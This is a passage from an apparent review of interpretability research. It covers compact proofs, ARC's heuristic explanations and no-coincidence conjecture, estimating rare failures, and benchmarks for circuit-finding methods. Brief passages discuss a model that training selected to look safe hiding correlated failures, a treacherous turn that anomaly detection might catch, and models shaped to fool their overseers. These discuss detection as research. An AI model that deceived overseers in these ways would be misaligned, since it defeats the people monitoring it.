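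Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the two descriptions, which had looked contradictory, both fit the individual neurons, but that neither explains how the neurons work together. The matrices move a small set of arrows onto one another, for example five evenly spaced arrows in a four-dimensional space. Each neuron deals with one pair of these arrows, and the sum over all pairs favours the right answer. If a neuron's response to one of the inputs has both properties the earlier papers describe, it must come from such a set of arrows.

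To test their account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to build an idealised network. This network is so symmetrical that one run shows how far the right answer leads on all 14,400 input pairs. The program then calculates how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The share of pairs that pass this test is the lower bound on the real network's accuracy.

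Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. For 45 of them the program proved an accuracy of at least 95%, and it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. For about half of the networks it proved nothing. Inspecting those, they found that many don't fit the explanation. Some leave out pairs of arrows. Without the networks that visibly deviate, the average bound rises from 50.4% to 91.7%. All 100 networks have the properties that Chughtai, Stander and their colleagues described, so the failed proofs revealed a difference that nobody had noticed.

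A similar program based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network. However, the coset explanation is informal, so Wu and colleagues had to turn it into a proof themselves, and they admit that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. It therefore seems that a loose bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, while a tight one is strong evidence for it. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that can't work by cosets and got results in the same direction as the originals, so interventions can refute an explanation but do less to confirm it.

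### Towards larger models

All these are toy networks, but two recent papers try to move towards larger models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a crosscoder could, in principle, yield a proof of a model's performance. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for several layers at once. Part of the error in the proof comes from features that affect one another, so the size of the error shows how strongly they interact and how much the dictionary leaves unexplained. A loose bound can therefore help diagnose these problems even if it guarantees nothing useful about the model's performance.

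*BlockCert* (2025) replaces the blocks of a trained transformer with explicit substitutes and attaches a certificate to each one. The certificate records how closely the substitute matches the original, and a small program can recheck it. This method scales more easily than a compact proof because it measures the match on a given dataset, but unlike a compact proof, the certificate doesn't cover inputs outside that dataset.

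### Exporting what a network has learned

Another way to use formal proof is to get rid of the network. In a September talk, *Neural network interpretability*, Tegmark (2026) proposes that AI systems export the algorithms and knowledge they have learned into formally verified code, much as people write down what they know. He calls this the ultimate challenge for interpretability and thinks recent progress in AI-powered verification can help.

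The best-known extraction so far comes from his group. In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update their activations after each item. Their program, MIPS, converts the activations into whole numbers so that the network can be written as a table of states and transitions. It then searches for a short logical or arithmetic formula that reproduces the table and writes the formula as Python code. For a network that tracks whether it has seen an odd number of 1s, the table would have two states, and the formula would be "new state = old state XOR input".

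MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 failed. Unlike GPT-4, MIPS didn't learn from code that people had written, so its solutions came from the networks. But these are short algorithms from small networks. To verify the Python code, someone still has to state what it should do and prove that it does it. The abstract of Tegmark's talk presents the full export as a goal and doesn't name any program exported from a network.

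If the export worked, a proof would show that the code meets its specification on every input. People could then run the code instead of the network, which would answer Rudin's objection to explanations that only imitate a black box. But the proof wouldn't show that the code does what the network did. Anyone who kept using the network would have to prove that separately, and would face the same accumulation of errors that Gross and colleagues did.

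Some gaps would remain even without the network. The proofs about the largest-number transformers treat the models' calculations as exact, although computers round. The team leaves this gap to future work, and existing methods can probably close it. Assumptions about the world are harder to guarantee. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes the doubts of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physical theory changes.

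Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only path to safe and controllable general AI is to build systems that "provably satisfy human-specified requirements". The most serious gap is that a proof can't show that people have specified the right requirements. Suppose the specification for the largest-number task is that the output must be at least as large as each of the four inputs. A program that always returns 63 provably meets it. The missing condition, that the output must be one of the inputs, is easy to spot here. A proof could also establish that the mortgage network's exported code applies the 30% and 70% limits exactly, but not that these limits are fair. Many other tasks have no specification to start from. Nobody can state exactly which arrangements of pixels show a sparrow, which is why people train networks to recognise one.

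## Heuristic explanations and the conjecture that they always exist

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst way its small errors could combine, even when nothing in the network makes them combine that way. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), written by Jacob Hilton for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), concludes that proof is therefore too strict a standard for large networks. ARC, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, had supported the research on compact proofs.

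Hilton thinks the trouble is that it's hard to prove that something has no structure. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimals of π, because they see no reason for any digit to be more common than the others, but nobody can prove it. Interpretability researchers are often in the same position. Suppose one curve-detecting neuron feeds another later in the network. To guarantee what the second one does, researchers would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, they assume there is no such neuron until somebody finds one.

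ARC wants to turn this habit into a method. A heuristic explanation gives a revisable best guess based on the structure pointed out so far, assuming by default that there is no other structure. ARC wrote such an explanation for the small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows one of the compact proofs but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

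### The presumption of independence

The default guess comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). If we have estimates of $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ but know nothing about how $A$ and $B$ are related, we presume they are independent and estimate $P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)P(B)$.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" are independent, there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin pairs up to $N$.

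Then someone points out a correlation between $x$ being prime and $x + 2$ being prime. If $x$ is a prime above 2, $x + 2$ is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime, so the estimate doubles. But $x$ also isn't divisible by 3, so $x + 2$ has only a 1/2 chance of not being divisible by 3, compared with 2/3 for a random number. That multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corrections for 5, 7 and so on are smaller, and all the corrections together bring the estimate to about 1.32 times the original.

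The first correction moved the multiplier from 1 to 2, which is further from 1.32 than 1 is. Christiano and colleagues accept that valid arguments sometimes make an estimate worse, and do not require steady improvement.

An overlooked correlation can also make an estimate completely wrong. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, but the same reasoning predicts about $N/\ln^2 N$ such pairs up to $N$, and infinitely many in total with probability 1. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for chance, but not for the possibility that someone overlooked something.

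Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition of such arguments they can't tell how often they would also support false conclusions.

The formal goal is a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the expression's value. As with expected values in probability, the estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. The estimator should also respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer regardless of the order or repetition of arguments. It should presume that two quantities are independent when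 no argument connects them.

A simple candidate estimator takes the midpoint of the bounds people have proved. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything else about them. The midpoint method then gives 1/2 for each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These estimates add up to 2, but the four products always add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Two of the properties are also informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think two quantities are related.

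### Counting surprise in bits

Hilton scores heuristic explanations by surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise. The first term counts how often something in the explanation worked out by chance. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a compact proof and the tightness of its bound, but both are measured in bits, so their sum can rank any two explanations. The idea is similar to description length.

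Hilton's example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs. The top half combines them using seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. The bottom half does the same with its own gates, and a final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
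|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so each counts as 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Noticing that the last gate is an OR and not an AND adds 1 bit, but each output then counts as only $\log_2(4/3) \approx 0.415$ bits.

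The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of every pair has a NOT gate, and in the later layers either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to disagree. If the AND and OR gates are otherwise random, the correlation between partners is −1 in the first layer and shrinks by half at each step, to −1/8 at the final gate. The chance that both halves are FALSE falls from 1/4 to 7/32, so the chance that the output is TRUE rises to 78.125%. Specifying the pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair, and saves only slightly more than that.

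The explanation becomes worthwhile with the last observation, that every AND gate in one half is paired with an OR gate in the other. This takes 7 bits to state and shows that the bottom half is the exact opposite of the top half. Since "something or its opposite" is always TRUE, no surprise remains.

Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and negating a copy of it. A circuit with random gates would show the whole pattern with probability $2^{-23}$, or about one in 8 million. These 23 bits match the structure he built in, so we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

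This final explanation is also a proof, but the 107.25-bit one removes more than half of the surprise without being a proof. The method even allows for a network that has memorised its answers, because a lookup table is a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total.

The totals depend on which alternative circuits are considered. Hilton counts 1 bit for the final OR gate because he considers only AND and OR. If he had treated all 16 possible two-input gates as equally likely, he would have counted 4 bits for the same observation. For a trained network, the list of alternatives is much less obvious.

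### An outrageous coincidence

Surprise accounting is useful only if surprising behaviour usually has a short explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a no-coincidence principle, which says that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of π's digits turned out to be 3s, for example, there should be an explanation that makes this unsurprising, even if it isn't a proof. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

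The circuits are reversible, which means that every gate maps different inputs to different outputs, so the whole circuit does too. A circuit $C$ has $3n$ wires and turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture claims that there is an algorithm $V$, running in polynomial time, that takes a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$ and meets two conditions:

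- Whenever $C$ has property $P$, some advice string makes $V$ accept, which we write as $V(C, \pi) = 1$. The string can't be too long: its length may grow only polynomially with the circuit.
- If someone picks a reversible circuit at random, then with 99% probability $V$ rejects it whatever the advice.

To see why $P$ would be an outrageous coincidence, treat a random circuit as a random shuffling of all strings of $3n$ bits. An input that ends in $n$ zeros has $2n$ bits left to vary, so there are $2^{2n}$ such inputs. Each of their outputs ends in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. The expected number of exceptions to $P$ is therefore $2^{2n} \times 2^{-n} = 2^n$, and if the outputs are roughly independent, the probability of no exceptions is

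$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n = 10$, the circuit has 30 wires, and 1,048,576 of its inputs end in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should produce outputs that end in ten zeros. The probability that none does is $e^{-1024}$, less than one in $10^{444}$.

Some circuits do have property $P$. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones. Such circuits make $P$ more common than the formula suggests, but their structure explains why they have it. According to the conjecture, every circuit with $P$ has some structure like this that a short advice string can describe.

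### What the verifier would have to do

For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice could be that each wire passes through exactly one NOT gate. $V$ would check this and accept. In general, $V$ needs a language that can describe every kind of structure that can produce $P$, and $V$ must be strict enough that no advice, however cleverly written, works for more than 1% of random circuits.

$V$ can't succeed by testing inputs, because even in a random circuit with $n = 100$, only about one in $2^{100}$ of the relevant inputs is an exception. ARC chose the property for this reason. Its first attempt concerned ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could handle those by trying a few random inputs, without any advice. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output on nearly every input, so it isn't surprising for a circuit to always output 1.

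The 1% allowance also matters, because it lets $V$ accept some circuits for which $P$ is false. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ without any visible pattern. The expected number of exceptions is then only 1 for each setting of the first $n$ bits. Neyman estimates the chance of $P$ at roughly $1/e$, or 37%, and thinks the unchanged bits should be enough for $V$ to accept, even though $P$ may well be false. If $V$ could never accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. NP = coNP would mean, for example, that every logic puzzle without a solution has a short proof that no solution exists.

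### Reasons to believe it

Nobody has proved the conjecture. Neyman thinks that if it's true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has $P$ by chance. He still thinks it's realistic to find a particular $V$ that seems to work.

There is a little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, the circuits generated by a method a commenter had suggested had the property for reasons obvious from looking at them. But small circuits have little room for a complicated reason. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. This makes it more useful if it's true, and also gives sceptics more claims to challenge.

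Hilton answers the objection that mathematics is full of meaningless coincidences by considering how many we should expect by chance. Ten bits are enough to specify any of about 1,000 possible coincidences, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, around ten should occur without a reason. The principle covers only coincidences that go well beyond what chance would predict.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for neural networks, in which the property is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. This is surprising only if a random network's outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, and the paper found that this depends on the function each neuron applies. With $\max(0, z)$, the outputs for different inputs become more and more alike as layers are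 added, but with $\max(0, z) - 0.40$, whose average is about zero for normally distributed $z$, they become nearly independent. The calculation ignores some effects of limited width, and for most such functions the result requires a width that grows exponentially with depth.

Dunbar and Aaronson don't take a side on the conjecture. If it's true, they argue, that is evidence that rare behaviour leaves structure people can detect. If it's false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them in AI models.

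### From existence to discovery

Even if a short explanation always exists, it may be impossible to find in practice. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, addressed this in a talk on 31 August, *Explaining computational phenomena* (2026). According to the abstract, he would formalise the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and argue from the history of mathematics that explanations might also be found efficiently. The abstract doesn't include the formalisation, but Christiano gives the historical argument in his announcement *Returning to ARC* (2026).

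Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, and he puts the chance of this at less than 50-50. Mathematicians found thousands of interesting phenomena by hand and could then reliably explain them by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated behaviour in networks, and ARC hopes it could also find the explanations.

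The history supports the second bet less strongly than the first. Mathematicians tend to study phenomena simple enough to state, and they could recognise a good explanation when they saw one. Gradient descent would need a numerical score for explanations, which surprise accounting doesn't yet provide for a trained network. Christiano says that anyone can currently measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

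### Competing with sampling

To measure its progress, ARC compares its methods with sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. The matching sampling principle, in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), asks for an estimator $G$ that does at least as well in the same time. It receives the network's weights $\theta$, an explanation $\pi$ about as long as the weights at most, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It may take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

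$$\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)])^2\bigr] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. The network $M_\theta$ has two inputs, a context $c$ and the input $x$ to average over. The context is included so that $\pi$ has to be useful for a question chosen at random from a great many, since $\pi$ could simply contain the answer to a single question.

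ARC also requires $G$ to be "mechanistic", meaning it must work from the network's structure and never assume that unseen outputs resemble the ones it has computed. Suppose a network outputs either 0 or 1, a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output, and it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that $G$ tries. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would count those 100 outputs and assume 0 for the rest. This estimate could be badly wrong, but ARC believes that some explanation would correct it in that case.

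The most developed test is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which uses networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm calculates the averages, variances and correlations of each layer's activations from those of the previous layer, without ever running the network. It can also include statistics that involve three or four activations at once, but it ignores any more complicated dependence.

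For example, if a neuron computes $\max(0, z)$ and $z$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average activation is 0.40. If a neuron in the next layer gives two such neurons weights of 0.5 and −0.2, its average input is $(0.5 - 0.2) \times 0.40 = 0.12$.

At a width of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they started to do worse than sampling when they tracked statistics of four activations. Wu and colleagues also prove that for a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a small enough error $\varepsilon$, the number of operations grows like $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the width, while for sampling it grows like $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. These comparisons all count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, as ARC's *Mechanistic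 estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because nobody has seriously optimised them for hardware.

These results show that analyzing a network's weights can sometimes reveal more than spending the same amount of computation on running it. But random networks are the easiest case, because they have hardly any structure to explain. ARC compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, with each training step as the inductive step. In a trained network, complicated dependencies that the algorithm ignores can become important, and the algorithm would need some form of advice that identifies them.

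*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that ARC has also developed estimators that compete with sampling on other random problems, including counting the solutions to random logic puzzles. In 2025, ARC claimed substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained final layer. It has since started a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

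### Estimating rare failures

Sampling is almost useless for events much rarer than one in the number of samples, because the samples will usually contain none. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's activation exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples, the algorithm had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. It remained better than every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about one in 50 million.

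ARC hopes to use such estimates to prevent catastrophic failures that never occur in testing. Neyman imagines a detector that labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds one time in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating this probability directly by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately. Developers could then train the model to reduce the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

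The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A model that training selected for looking safe might have this kind of hidden correlation, so the explanation would have to be thorough enough to reveal it.

Wu and colleagues tried training with their estimates only once, in a small experiment. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

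### The right output for an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) other intended use for heuristic explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model's output seems normal but has an unusual cause. Filan (2023), who interviewed Mark Xu about it, describes the hope that strange events inside a network could warn people of a treacherous turn, when an AI system that has behaved well suddenly turns against them. Similarly, ARC wants to formalise explanations to identify when a new input may lead to anomalous behaviour.

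In the mortgage example, suppose everyone the bank has approved so far had payments under 30% of income. The network would still have approved them all if we had forced the activation $h_2$ to zero. Then someone applies with payments at 40% of income and a loan for half of the property's value. The network approves her too, but only because of $h_2$, so a detector would flag the approval.

Nothing is wrong in this case, since $h_2$ produces the exemption for well-secured loans and the bank hadn't needed it before. A detector would have to distinguish harmless novelties like this from dangerous ones, or people would soon ignore it. It would also need a definition of "the same reason". According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Mike Winer, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Winer writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how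 it would work, and that the idea is mostly on hold.

### No general algorithm

Winer also acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and no general way to find structure, write it down and give it to an estimator. ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and he says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Real inputs are also difficult to handle, because no formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. He would allow sampling for these inputs because, although training may have shaped the model to fool us, nothing has shaped the world's data that way.

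Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that explanations can be found from the weights alone. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. A scrambled network could still have a short explanation, made up of the original program and the steps that scrambled it, but nobody could recover this from the finished weights. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. In one version of the matching sampling principle, an explaining program runs alongside training and takes about as long.

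### Explanations that people can't read

ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations. Neyman writes that one could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, since only an algorithm has to use it. This is reasonable, because people may not be able to follow the structures that matter for safety. But a network with such an explanation would not be a glass box in the sense of a system whose workings people can read. People would get reliable answers to particular questions, such as how often the model fails, but they would have to know which questions to ask.

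The explanations may not be checkable either. Suppose training tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. A program that writes the explanation during this search can record the high average, but it can't give a short argument that would convince anyone who didn't see the search. Neyman therefore doesn't require the estimator to verify its explanation, so people who relied on its estimates would have to trust the program that wrote the explanation.

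## How a definition of explanation can be tested

If a network fails often enough, anyone can check an estimate of its failure rate by running it and counting the failures. Most explanations make claims that can't be checked this way, such as that a certain activation stores a missed payment. To test such a claim, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer, or know that there isn't one.

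A test can fail because of the definition, the method, or the particular explanation. A definition specifies what counts as an explanation, a method searches for something that meets the definition, and an explanation is what the method returns for a particular network. Suppose a program looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces GPT-2's answers and returns one with useless connections. The program has failed to find the smallest circuit, but the definition may be fine. If researchers instead try every possible circuit and the smallest one that reproduces the answers still misdescribes the network, the definition is at fault.

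### Networks with a planted algorithm

Researchers can write an algorithm into a network and see whether a method finds it. Tracr, by Lindner and colleagues, compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses two such networks, one that reverses a sequence and one that computes the fraction of its input that is the letter x. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, is another set of networks with known circuits. It inspired part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), for which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network to use a known circuit for naming the person who receives something.

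Most methods score every connection for importance. On the planted network, a method's grade is the probability that a random connection from the true circuit outranks a random connection from outside it. Suppose two true connections score 0.9 and 0.4, and three others score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a true connection with one of the others, and the true connection scores higher in five of them, so the grade is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

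In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true circuit, so Mueller and colleagues measure how closely a circuit imitates the model. They keep the circuit's connections and replace all other values with those from a counterfactual input, usually one with a different right answer. Let $m$ be how strongly the network prefers the right answer to the one that fits the counterfactual input. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ to the model $N$ is

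$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $\emptyset$ is the network with every connection replaced. If the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does, $f$ is 1. To avoid depending on one circuit size, the benchmark averages the distance from 1 over circuits $C_k$ that keep a share $k$ of the connections:

$$\text{distance} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk.$$

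The table compares some methods on both measures. Exact patching replaces one connection's value at a time and records the effect. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all these effects at once. A more careful version averages the gradients over several points, as Integrated Gradients does.

| Method | Grade on the planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
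|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, slopes averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Exact patching gave the closest imitation of GPT-2, but on the planted network it ranked the true connections below the others 72% of the time. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. The second is that it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when many change together, but attribution patching also treats connections one at a time and did much better, so this can't explain the gap. Chance may also have affected the result, since there was only one planted network and even the random scores, averaged over three tries, came out at 0.44 instead of 0.5.

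A planted circuit is simpler than most of what training produces. Trained networks can store the same information twice or spread it over many neurons, so a method that succeeds on planted circuits may still fail on trained networks. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because if a method can't find a simple circuit that is certainly there, there is little reason to trust it on other networks.

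The benchmark's second score is the average of $f$, which rewards circuits for getting the right answer. It can exceed 1 because leaving out parts that push towards the wrong answer makes a circuit more confident than the model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 3.20 for one version of attribution patching on Google's model Gemma-2 2B. Circuits with that average must have a distance of at least about 2.2, but the same method also achieves a distance of 0.04. The two scores must therefore belong to different circuits, and only the circuits with the small distance are a plausible explanation of the model.

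Arad and colleagues report on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign when the team resampled the data. No method did best in every case. The results include no scores on the planted network for any of the new methods, so they don't show whether these methods find truer circuits or only ones that better imitate the model's behavior.

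The benchmark's other half uses interchange intervention accuracy to test claims about what a model stores. Selected neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B reached 53% on average across layers for the country a city belongs to. Features from a sparse autoencoder reached 50%, and a linear map trained for the purpose reached 58%. In the competition, a simple non-linear map reached 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such a map may itself have learned the variable, as it did in the untrained models of Sutter and colleagues.

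Mueller and colleagues also looked for the 1 that a person carries when adding 17 and 25. In Gemma, no method did better than chance. The test can't distinguish between a model that has no such variable and one that stores it in a form the maps can't capture. In Llama, the best average was 54%, and the non-linear map that did well on countries got 53%, which is weak evidence that the map isn't the problem.

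### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested each place in the brain separately, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. With a false positive rate of 5%, 1,000 tests produce about 50 findings even when there is no real effect to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has this problem and others that are harder to fix.

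In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran an early control of this kind on neural networks by replacing image classifiers' weights with random numbers. Some saliency maps still looked plausible, but a map that hardly changes when the weights are randomized can't show what the network learned.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), by Heap and colleagues, applies the same idea to sparse autoencoders. Researchers often grade an autoencoder's features by having a language model describe when each one is active and checking how well the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. Heap and colleagues found seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights, and the automated grades didn't distinguish them from features of trained models. The descriptions can still be accurate, because a random network receives real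 text and a feature can respond reliably to a certain word even if the network has learned nothing. A high grade is therefore no evidence that the feature is part of a learned computation.

Méloux and colleagues turn the control into a statistical test. Choose a score $T$ for how well an explanation fits, and apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies of it. The p-value is

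$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least } T}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, if no copy matches the trained network, and 0.095 if one does.

They tried this on probes, simple programs that read information from activations. They trained probes on BERT, an older Google language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of the model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the copies. BERT's other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word at the start, and it remains after passing through random layers.

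The choice of what to randomise therefore affects what the test shows. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. They then randomised the layers but kept the learned numbers for each word. Those numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the activations after the random layers accounted for about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better, so the model does seem to compute something about geography. If the researchers had compared the trained model only with guessing, they would have attributed to its layers information that was already in the numbers for each word.

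A better score on the trained network than on the random copies shows only that training made a difference. A probe can detect information the network never uses, and a false account of a trained network can still fit that network better than any account fits a random one.

### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Someone who proposes one should state which questions it has to answer, which forms it may take and how to measure its errors. The questions can include what happens after an intervention. If $q(N)$ is the network's true answer to a question $q$, $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ gives, and $D$ the size of the error, then the best explanation minimises

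$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\bigl[D(q(N), S_e(q))\bigr].$$

Interchange intervention accuracy equals $1 - L(e)$ when every question is about a swap and each wrong answer counts as 1. If several explanations tie for the lowest $L(e)$, researchers should report all of them.

Evaluations of explanations should also report how uncertain their accuracy estimates are, but they seldom do. The benchmark's private test for simple multiple-choice questions has only 50 questions. If a hypothesis predicts the right result on 45 of 50 independent questions, its accuracy is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A rival hypothesis that scores 85% might well be more accurate. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so even a narrow one doesn't make an explanation identifiable.

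Méloux and colleagues admit that the approach still lets people choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, but it makes the choice visible. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

A small circuit that does a task is supposed to have three properties, and Shi and colleagues wrote a test for each.

- Equivalence. The circuit should do as well as the model. On a random input, the probability that the circuit does better should be between 40% and 60%.
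- Independence. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, then how well the rest of the network does without it should be statistically unrelated to how well the full model does.
- Minimality. Every connection should matter. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit, which presumably do nothing, and measure the effect of removing a connection from them. A real connection should matter more than 90% of these.

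They tested the two Tracr networks and four published circuits from trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, both programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction: continue a phrase that appeared earlier | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring: give the next variable name in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Recipient: name the person who receives something | fail | fail | fail |
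| Greater-than: complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | fail | fail | fail |

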